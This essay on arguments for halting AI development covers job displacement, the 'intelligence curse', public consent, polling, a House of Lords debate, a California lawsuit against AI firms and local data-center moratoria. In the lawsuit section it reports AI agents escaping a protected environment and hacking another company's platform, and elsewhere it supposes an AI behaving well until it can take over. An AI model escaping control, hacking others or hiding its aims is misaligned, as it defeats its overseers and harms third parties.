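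Limited adoption may explain why the effects are still small. In the Census Bureau survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), 18% of US firms used AI in some business function around the start of 2026, or 32% if larger employers are given more weight. Of the firms using AI, 66% had it assist with tasks and only 2% reported cutting jobs. By December the Census figure was 25.0% of workplaces. Surveys of employees give higher numbers, because people often use a chatbot at work without their employer having decided to adopt one. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of people using generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025.

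### Forecasts

Executives expect AI to affect employment more in the coming years than it has so far. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years. They predicted that it would cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three, with about two-thirds of the cut coming from reduced hiring. American executives predicted a 1.2% cut, while American employees thought AI would increase employment at their firms by about 0.5%.

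The leaders of AI companies disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Fairlie and Wu note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Sam Altman of OpenAI says AI has so far displaced fewer workers than he expected.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, has long doubted that AI would raise productivity as much as Wall Street predicts. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that Amodei's forecast was still unrealistic. But he also said that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, with huge disruptive effects. Guggenheim presents this as 10% displacement within a decade, but Acemoglu was describing what AI will be able to do, and employers may keep workers whose jobs AI could do.

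Goldman's estimate is similar. Its economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers if it eventually raises productivity by 15% (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In June, Briggs had estimated that AI would displace about 15 million people in the US over a decade.

Acemoglu was one of more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, who signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* in July 2026. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They call for research and for new policies and institutions, but not for a halt. Within days the list had nearly 2,000 names, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed, told Guggenheim that the statement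 was too weak because it set no principle for governments to follow. He wants companies to design AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

### Would workers have time to adjust?

Fifteen million people over ten years is 1.5 million a year. US employers already lay off or dismiss about 20 million people a year, so the number alone doesn't make the adjustment impossible. But adjusting is harder for people whose whole occupation is shrinking. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers need about five weeks longer to find a job, that the new job is often exposed to AI as well, and that people aged 35 and over suffer most.

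The losses may also come in bursts. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and held steady when the economy was growing. Companies tend to automate when they need to cut costs. The low layoff counts of late 2026 are therefore weak evidence that workers are safe. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman regards the expected wave as delayed. A recession could bring several years' worth of displacement in one year, when other jobs are scarce.

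Governments can provide income support quickly in an emergency. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19, although some states took weeks longer to pay. Such benefits suit people who will eventually find other work.

A law against replacing workers with AI would be harder to write. So far, the people most affected are those whom employers never hired. A rule that made layoffs more expensive wouldn't help them and might hurt them, because firms hire more cautiously when they can't easily dismiss people. Subsidizing wages in first jobs would fit the evidence better.

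The displacement that Acemoglu and Briggs foresee would be painful, but governments have the means to deal with it. The argument from speed supports a halt only if change comes much faster than that. It would if AI became able to do all white-collar work before 2028, which Lifland and colleagues consider about as likely as not. Retraining an accountant for another office job makes little sense if AI will take over that job before she has learned to do it. In that case, a moratorium would give workers time to adjust, which government benefits could not.

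### Who gets the gains?

Suppose that all 15 million displaced Americans were out of work at the same time and that everyone still employed produced 15% more. Total output would still rise by nearly 5%, or about $1.4 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Paying each displaced worker $65,000 a year to replace their wages would cost about $1 trillion. The government would have to collect most of the gain, but nobody would need to be poorer than before. If many of the displaced found other jobs, the cost would fall and output would rise further.

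A halt would give up much of this gain to stop owners from keeping it, so taxation looks like the better remedy if governments are willing to use it. They may not be, since AI companies can lobby against taxes and move profits abroad.

Shared ownership would give people a claim on the profits that doesn't depend on a new tax each year. Alaska has done something like this since 1982, paying residents an annual dividend from a public fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, with the state short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's payout, and the Alaska Supreme Court later upheld the veto. Individually owned shares would be harder to take back, though people short of money might sell them.

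### The intelligence curse

Alaskans could vote Walker out, and he gave up his re-election campaign in 2018. People may find it harder to punish a government that doesn't need them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) explain why by comparing AI with oil.

Countries rich in oil or minerals often end up poorer and worse governed than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine emphasize that governments that live on oil revenue have little reason to build hospitals and schools, because they need only enough workers to get the oil to the port. If AI produced most of a country's income, both employers and the government would have less reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse and expect it to be worse than the resource curse, because oil still takes workers to extract and eventually runs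 out.

*The Intelligence Curse* describes how firms would replace their workers with AI from the bottom up, which it calls "pyramid replacement". A firm first stops hiring junior staff, then uses a recession or a bad quarter to lay off the ones it has, and continues upward until AI replaces the managers too. The fall in hiring of young people fits the first step, but the later steps are still a prediction. In the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

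Not all oil states treat their people badly, however. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap drones.

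A commenter on the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, two of its other examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions prevent the curse. The same objection applies to Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Princeton University describes a model in which regions that start with more human and social capital are more likely to escape the curse, but an outside shock can push even a diversified economy into a dependence that is hard to leave. If AI has similar effects, rich democracies start with an advantage they could lose and might not regain.

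Drago and Laine still oppose a pause. They think it would put a great deal of power in a few hands, and that centralized control is the most likely cause of the intelligence curse. They propose defenses against AI disasters, stronger democratic institutions, and wide access to AI that makes people more productive. An advocate of a halt can reply that AI that makes workers more productive is hard to separate from AI that replaces them, because a model good enough to help an accountant with every part of her job is nearly good enough to do it without her.

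Income support does little for workers' bargaining power, since it makes them dependent on the state. Limits on replacing workers help more because employers continue to need people. Hollywood writers won some of these limits in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Their contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit. The strike worked because studios still needed writers. Other workers can bargain for similar limits only while their employers still need them, and a halt could preserve their chance to do so.

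### Using unrest over automation to win a ban

Job loss could also help people win a ban they want for another reason. Sterri and Skjelbred want a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research because they fear AI could end human existence. Their article, *Automation and Its Discontents*, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, responds to a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne.

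Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing AI accidents could make extinction more likely. The public probably won't support a ban on research into potentially dangerous systems until it has seen AI do harm, so preventing small accidents may also prevent the ban. They suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use each accident or near miss to campaign for the ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone is justified in raising the risk of serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. A dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, so there would be no earlier accidents to use.

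Sterri and Skjelbred's alternative is to use anger about unemployment, which is harder to explain away and which labor movements could organize across borders. The anger depends on jobs disappearing quickly, because gradual losses give governments time to make concessions and lead people to blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might have to speed up automation and oppose labor protections, taxes on AI and a basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. Under this plan, some AI safety advocates would speed up automation while others organized the workers it hurt. The plan could fail if the public found out.

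They call this ethically dubious, but less so than allowing accidents, because most people accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They also admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power or make skilled people more willing to misuse AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred's argument depends on the premise that AI poses an existential risk. Without it, they would be hurting workers to get a ban that served no purpose. Someone who wants a halt for workers' sake should support the protections that Sterri and Skjelbred might oppose. The two groups could campaign together for a while, but a government could divide them by offering generous income support, which would satisfy many workers without reducing the risk of extinction.

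Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the plan may also come too late, but they expect mass automation to arrive before extinction becomes a danger, because AI companies must sell products to pay for the next models. METR's evidence that AI is already accelerating Anthropic's research weakens that argument, since a company's models can improve quickly before most other employers have reorganized around them. For now, few workers have been laid off because of AI, and graduates who never get an interview have no coworkers to strike with.

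### Jobs that existing models can already do

A halt on training would leave today's models on sale, and employers are far from making full use of them. Three-quarters of US workplaces did not use AI in December 2026. Factories began buying electric motors in the 1880s, but much of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. If AI spreads similarly, existing models could displace many workers during a halt, especially in a recession. Briggs's forecast rests on a productivity assumption that Goldman was already using in August 2025, so it doesn't appear to depend on models released since then. A halt might even encourage some firms to automate, because they could reorganize around a model without worrying that a better one would soon make the changes obsolete.

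Some kinds of halt would also eliminate jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022. A ban on building data centers, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, would end much of that work early.

A halt could protect the jobs that existing models can't do, but nobody has a reliable count of them. If the aim is to give workers time to adjust, the halt could end once better unemployment insurance and a tax on AI profits were in place. If the aim is to preserve workers' bargaining power, those laws would be a poor reason to end it, because a later government that no longer needed workers could repeal them.

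## Halting because the public has not consented

Workers can strike to influence how their employer uses AI, but hardly anyone outside a few companies has a say in whether those companies build the next model. Some people think this is itself a reason to stop. A stockbroker who bets a client's savings without asking has wronged the client, even if the odds were good and the bet paid off. Likewise, they argue, companies may not impose large risks or irreversible social change on everyone without authorization, even if the outcome would probably be good.

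People who argue for a halt because the public has not consented may mean different things. If they think each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, the halt should end when the risk is low enough. If they think people have a right to share in decisions that will reshape their society, whether or not those decisions are dangerous, it should end when the public has approved. If they only want companies to wait until legislatures have had time to act, it should end on a fixed date.

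### A right not to be put at risk

The philosopher David McCarthy defended a right against imposed risk in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997). Taken literally, such a right would forbid much of ordinary life, because drivers put pedestrians at risk, and airliners put people on the ground at risk, without their consent. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights, and doubted that a theory of natural rights could give a principled answer.

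The size of the risk doesn't clearly distinguish AI from cars. Even if AI-assisted outbreaks added an expected 100,000 deaths a year, the yearly risk to each of the world's 8 billion people would rise by an average of 1 in 80,000. Road crashes in the United States kill about 40,000 people a year, or roughly 1 in 8,500 Americans.

Other philosophers have tried to explain why driving is acceptable. In 1972, the legal theorist George Fletcher pointed to reciprocity, since drivers expose one another to similar risks. Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This could cover a child too young to drive, who imposes no risk on drivers but benefits from ambulances and deliveries.

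AI fails Fletcher's test because a farmer who has never used a chatbot poses no danger to an AI company. It might pass Hansson's if AI led to better medicines and the farmer could get them, but nobody has arranged for that. Compensation is also less certain than on the roads, where most drivers must carry insurance. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI companies, cites a warning from Anthropic to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

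Another difference is that governments have authorized driving and flying. Legislatures set speed limits and require licenses, and voters can replace the legislators. American regulators approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and they want any failure that would destroy the plane to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Pedestrians and passengers did not consent individually, but they live under rules their representatives made. This justifies driving better than individual consent does, and the objection to AI then becomes one about collective decisions.

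### A right to share in the decision

The public's right to refuse frontier AI doesn't depend on the technology being dangerous. People might reasonably refuse to live in a society where machines do most of the work, even if everyone in it were safe and rich.

But companies in free societies may generally sell new products, as they did smartphones, without a public vote unless a law forbids it. The public responds later, as schools did when they banned phones from classrooms. This is usually good enough, but not if the change removes people's power to respond, as it would if the arguments about gradual disempowerment or workers' bargaining power are right. The right to share in the decision therefore supports a halt only when combined with one of those arguments or another reason to think the change is irreversible.

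A halt also affects people who haven't agreed to it. A patient whose disease a future model might help cure would have to wait, and might die before the cure is found. If everyone affected had to consent, neither continuing nor halting would be allowed. People therefore have to decide through some collective procedure, and they might decide to continue.

### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

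The best-known demand for public consent is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence statement released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is both broad scientific agreement that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

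*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists many of the first signatories. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and five Nobel laureates, among them Daron Acemoglu, an economist who doubts the most dramatic forecasts of job loss. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Irish president Mary Robinson, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI.

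The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015. Anyone could sign, so the total shows that the campaign reached many supporters but does not measure what share of the public agrees.

The prohibition could be lifted only with both scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and public buy-in. Even if every leading scientist were convinced that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would stay in force while most people opposed building it. The introduction to the statement gives reasons other than extinction to oppose superintelligence, including economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity.

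Not everyone treats the second condition, public buy-in, as important. Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) quoted only the safety condition. Bengio and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, asked for both safety and a much stronger public say. Aguirre complained that no developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

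The statement doesn't specify which public must agree, how large a majority counts as strong, or who would measure it. A law would have to settle all of this, or officials could keep the prohibition in place for as long as they liked. The law could require more than a simple majority, as many constitutions do for amendments because amendments are hard to reverse.

### What opinion polls show

In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone can oppose unregulated development and still want companies to build superintelligence under regulation.

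Independent pollsters have mostly asked about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 American adults that the Associated Press and the research organization NORC conducted in late September 2026. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives a similar figure, 63%, from a survey in February.

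The two polls differ more in their other answers. In Pew's poll, 16% were unsure, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everyone gave a definite answer, and 27% chose "about right". Opinion may have changed between February and September, but some people who choose "about right" may have no view.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. A strict licensing system could satisfy both groups.

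Small changes in a poll question's wording alter what the answers mean. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", and 74% said it was not, up from 69% a year earlier. Because the question is about use, this result supports use restrictions at least as much as a halt. The same poll found that 51% thought AI was moving faster than they had expected. This differs from the "too fast" result because people who welcome the pace could give the same answer.

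Polls by advocacy groups require particular care to interpret. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) presented 1,004 likely voters with pairs of opposing statements, and more than eight in ten backed human oversight. The institute's summary contrasts oversight with "fast-and-loose development", an option few people would choose. The majority might have been different if voters had been asked to choose between slower and faster medical cures.

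These questions don't measure how much people care. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote based on taxes or abortion. Politicians have less reason to act on a view that doesn't decide votes, and people who have thought little about a subject change their minds more easily. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. The issue seems to be becoming more important to voters, especially in local votes on data centers, but people may oppose a nearby data center for reasons unrelated to AI.

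### Time for legislatures to act

The most modest argument from consent is that companies are changing AI faster than lawmakers can respond. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. By the time the Act entered into force in August 2024, ChatGPT had appeared and lawmakers had added rules for general-purpose models. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, as METR's figures suggest, a similar delay would leave lawmakers much further behind.

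Some people inside the industry share this concern. In July, employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Company leaders have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

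A legislature that is slow to pass a licensing law might still pass a moratorium, because a law that stops new training above some limit for a year is much shorter. Companies now gain from every month in which lawmakers fail to agree, but during a moratorium that delay would hurt them. They would then have reason to help finish the permanent rules, though also to lobby for weak ones.

Halting AI to give lawmakers more time works only if they are willing to regulate it but need longer to do so. A parliament that has decided against regulating AI would have no use for another year.

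### The House of Lords debate

The House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, held on 29 January 2026, showed both problems. Hansard (2026), the UK Parliament's official record, contains the speeches, which were limited to about four minutes each. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour member supported by the campaign group ControlAI, asked what plans the government had to propose a moratorium.

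Lord Hunt's best example of acting in time was Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research in the 1980s. It proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when, he said, scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, so it settled the moral question before anyone could reach the limit. He also cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that countries can agree to control dangerous technologies.

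Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium, and Baroness Foster urged the government to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence. Most supporters cited the risk of extinction or loss of control, not a lack of public consent. Lord Clement-Jones came closest to arguing from consent when he cited an international call for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. He added that ministers had promised binding regulation in July 2024 but had produced neither a consultation nor a draft law.

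Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable and preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on compulsory safety testing. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda be first to build superintelligence, which he said would take fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be easier to hide. That claim is doubtful for frontier training today. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that such training needs huge, visible data centers, and that many steps in making the chips each depend on only one to three companies worldwide.

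The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not propose a moratorium. She defended the government's policy of regulating most AI where people use it, through existing regulators, and said the government was ready to take further action. Her reply suggests that it had chosen a different approach and wasn't just short of time.

### The California lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

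California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- developing human-level AI or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
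- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also allege a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as public health. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna.

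Their evidence includes a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

The lawsuit relies mostly on a right not to be put at risk. It gives less support to a right to share in the decision, because a single judge would decide the case under a law not written with AI training in mind. Past hacking also justifies an order against hacking better than it justifies a ban on all new models, so the nonprofits need to show that the companies can't develop models without such harm. No court had ruled by the day after the filing.

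Florida has made a narrower request in its own case against OpenAI, asking a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida's motion was still pending in November.

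### Who could consent, and to what

One objection is that voters already have representatives, who have often chosen not to halt. Trump won an election and opposes slowing AI down. Anyone who appeals to a right to share in collective decisions has to accept that their side may lose, and can't use a poll to override an elected government's decision.

Elections are a crude way to settle a single issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, so many voters who want a change have no obvious way to vote for it. Congress has also never voted to approve superintelligence. A new product is normally legal unless a legislature bans it, but the absence of a ban is a weaker basis for a change that no later legislature could undo.

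Even an explicit vote by Congress would represent only about 4% of the world's people. Americans can't consent on behalf of Nigerians to a pandemic risk or a collapse in wages, or to giving up new medicines. An international treaty would come closer to global consent, though it could take a long time and some of the governments signing it wouldn't be elected. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had 46 signatories and wasn't universally ratified until 2009, although Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that every country signed it within two years of 1987. It still worked, because the countries that made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals joined early. A treaty among the countries that train frontier models might work for the same reason, but it would leave most of humanity unconsulted.

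Finally, people can authorize a risk by regulating it, as they do with driving. Belfield suggests that companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need a regulator's approval before they start, as with rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The regulator would approve a run only if satisfied that the risk was low. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, also demands democratic control. Elected legislators could exercise it by setting the standard for approval.

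Requiring a regulator's approval before training would answer most of the complaint about consent without stopping every company. But it can begin with a halt. If the requirement took effect before the regulator was set up, companies would have to wait until it opened, and the length of the wait would depend on how quickly the government could hire people able to judge the applications.

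## Stopping data centers over electricity, water and local costs

A company needs local or state permits to build a data center for frontier AI training, even though no national regulator has to approve the training run itself. Hundreds of local governments have used this power to pause construction, most of them in 2026. Their usual reasons are electricity bills, water and noise, which would apply equally to data centers that ran no AI.

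### What a data center costs its neighbors

A 100-megawatt data center running around the clock uses about as much electricity in a year as 80,000 American homes. The utility has to be able to supply it even on the hottest summer afternoons, when air conditioning use is highest, so it may need to build new power plants and lines. A regulated utility recovers the cost of what it builds, plus a profit, through its customers' bills, and state regulators decide how much each group of customers pays.

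Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, shows how other customers can end up paying part of the cost. In August 2025 regulators let the utility Entergy Louisiana build three gas plants, totaling 2,262 megawatts, to power the data center. Entergy expected the plants to cost about $3.2 billion. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but gas plants usually run for 30 or more. If Entergy spreads the cost evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion will be left when the contract ends. If Meta then left and nobody else wanted the power, that would come to about $1,450 for each of Entergy Louisiana's 1.1 million customers, before interest. Customers also share the cost of a $550 million transmission line, another $500 each. Entergy says the line makes the grid more reliable for everyone and that Meta's payments help with costs such as storm repairs.

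The chips turn nearly all of this electricity into heat. Evaporating water is often the cheapest way to remove it. Closed systems reuse the same water but usually need more electricity. The cooling equipment hums day and night, and operators regularly test the diesel generators they keep for power cuts. Construction also changes the surrounding area. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on two mothers in Hilliard, Ohio, who had turned against data centers after Amazon broke ground beside a playground. One missed the deer that used to look out from the trees, and the other could now hear the highway from her house.

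In return, a data center can pay a locality a lot of property tax without adding students to its schools. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) mentions a community in south Georgia that lost its biggest employer and 70% of its tax base, and is now trying to attract a data center. States often offset some of the revenue with tax breaks. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centers cost it $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Arizona has imposed a three-year freeze on new exemptions, and Ohio and Illinois have paused theirs, according to Tech Newsday's *Arizona freezes new data center tax breaks for three years* (2026).

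### The evidence on bills and water

A large new customer can lower or raise the price of electricity for everyone else, depending on how much it adds to the utility's fixed costs. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The average falls to 9.2 cents if serving the data center adds $100 million a year in fixed costs, but rises to 10.8 cents if it adds $300 million.

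Growing demand for electricity can raise or lower prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared US states from 2019 to 2024 and found that average inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall where demand grew most. In North Dakota, demand grew by more than a third and real prices fell. But cheap power attracts data centers, and many utilities had spare capacity in those years that they have since used up.

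The best evidence on the other side comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM pays power plants to commit to being available when demand peaks. For the year that began in June 2025, the price of those commitments was nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost, or about $140 per person, to existing and expected data centers. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that data centers were paying their fair share under current rates, but projected that rapid growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, on top of inflation.

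So residents have good reason to worry about their bills, at least where the grid has little room left. A town that bans data centers can keep out the noise, but if the developer builds in the next county, or three states away on the same grid, the town's residents still pay the higher price for capacity.

Water is more of a local problem. Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or less than 50 million a day. American golf courses use more than a billion a day. Virginia's auditors found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. A different cooling system might help a town in that position.

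### The legal tools

Local governments mostly use zoning to restrict data centers. They can ban them outright, confine them to industrial land or require a minimum distance from houses, as AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* explains. A council that has no rules for data centers can also declare a moratorium and stop accepting applications while it writes some. Most moratoria last 6 to 12 months, according to *Moratorium Nation*, an online inventory. The first ones it lists date from 2018, when a few places in Washington State paused cryptocurrency mining.

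State regulators can deal with bills directly through a tariff, the schedule of prices and conditions for a class of customers. Since July 2025, a new data center above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's territory has had to pay for at least 85% of the power it says it needs, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. This protects other customers if the data center turns out smaller than promised. It also discouraged developers who had been asking for power they might never use, and requests to the utility fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.)

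States can also withhold environmental permits or pass statewide moratoria. By late July 2026, at least 15 had considered a moratorium, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center report described by S&P Global. In Virginia, the world's largest data center market, legislators defeated a bill to pause final local approvals until July 2028 or until the backlog of grid connections cleared, and a similar effort failed in Georgia (McGuireWoods, *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry*).

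### Maine, New York and Texas

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centers. The bill, LD 307, would have applied to those above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Supporters said that they strained the grid and raised bills, while industry groups warned that projects would go to neighboring states (JURIST, *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. According to the Rockefeller Institute, she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

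On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order No. 62, which pauses state environmental permits for data centers above roughly 50 megawatts. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* lists the order's reasons as reliability, rising bills, limited grid capacity, fresh water and the wider environment. State agencies must study these effects during the pause. Hochul promised in a press release that the pause would last up to a year, but according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026), the order sets no deadline for the main environmental study, so it isn't clear when the pause has to end.

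State legislators had already passed a stricter bill, which would pause data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year, set separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, and set renewable energy targets (summarized by Hodgson Russ). On December 2 they were still pressing Hochul to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

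Texas matters more to the industry than either. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until the state had audited every data center that wanted to connect to its grid (Cobler (2026), *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The audit covered up to 300 projects, most of them data centers (Cobler (2026), *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). On September 21, with an election approaching, Abbott also paused environmental permits (Cobler (2026), *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Regulators were processing the permits again by November 17, three weeks before the grid operator planned to file its audit (Foxhall (2026), *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). Abbott lost the election to his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa. She had promised a moratorium until the legislature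 protects household bills, gives communities a voice and ends tax incentives for data centers, so the permits may stop again in 2027.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states, in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described them all as restrictions, but 13 were proposals in the industry's favor, which voters rejected. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives the results for the election site Ballotpedia:

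| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Voters approved a full ban | 5 |
| Voters approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centers | 12 |
| Voters approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Voters approved another limit or a statement of opposition | 7 |
| Voters rejected a proposal that favored data centers | 13 |
| Voters rejected a limit on data centers | 1 |

The last row is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, where the company Applied Digital began building a data center in 2025. Voters there overwhelmingly rejected a requirement for extra review of large industrial projects, as Fortune reported in a passage that Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes. (Fortune counted 45 measures nationwide.)

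More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where Defiance and three other towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). All three moratoria were in Maine and came six months after Mills's veto.

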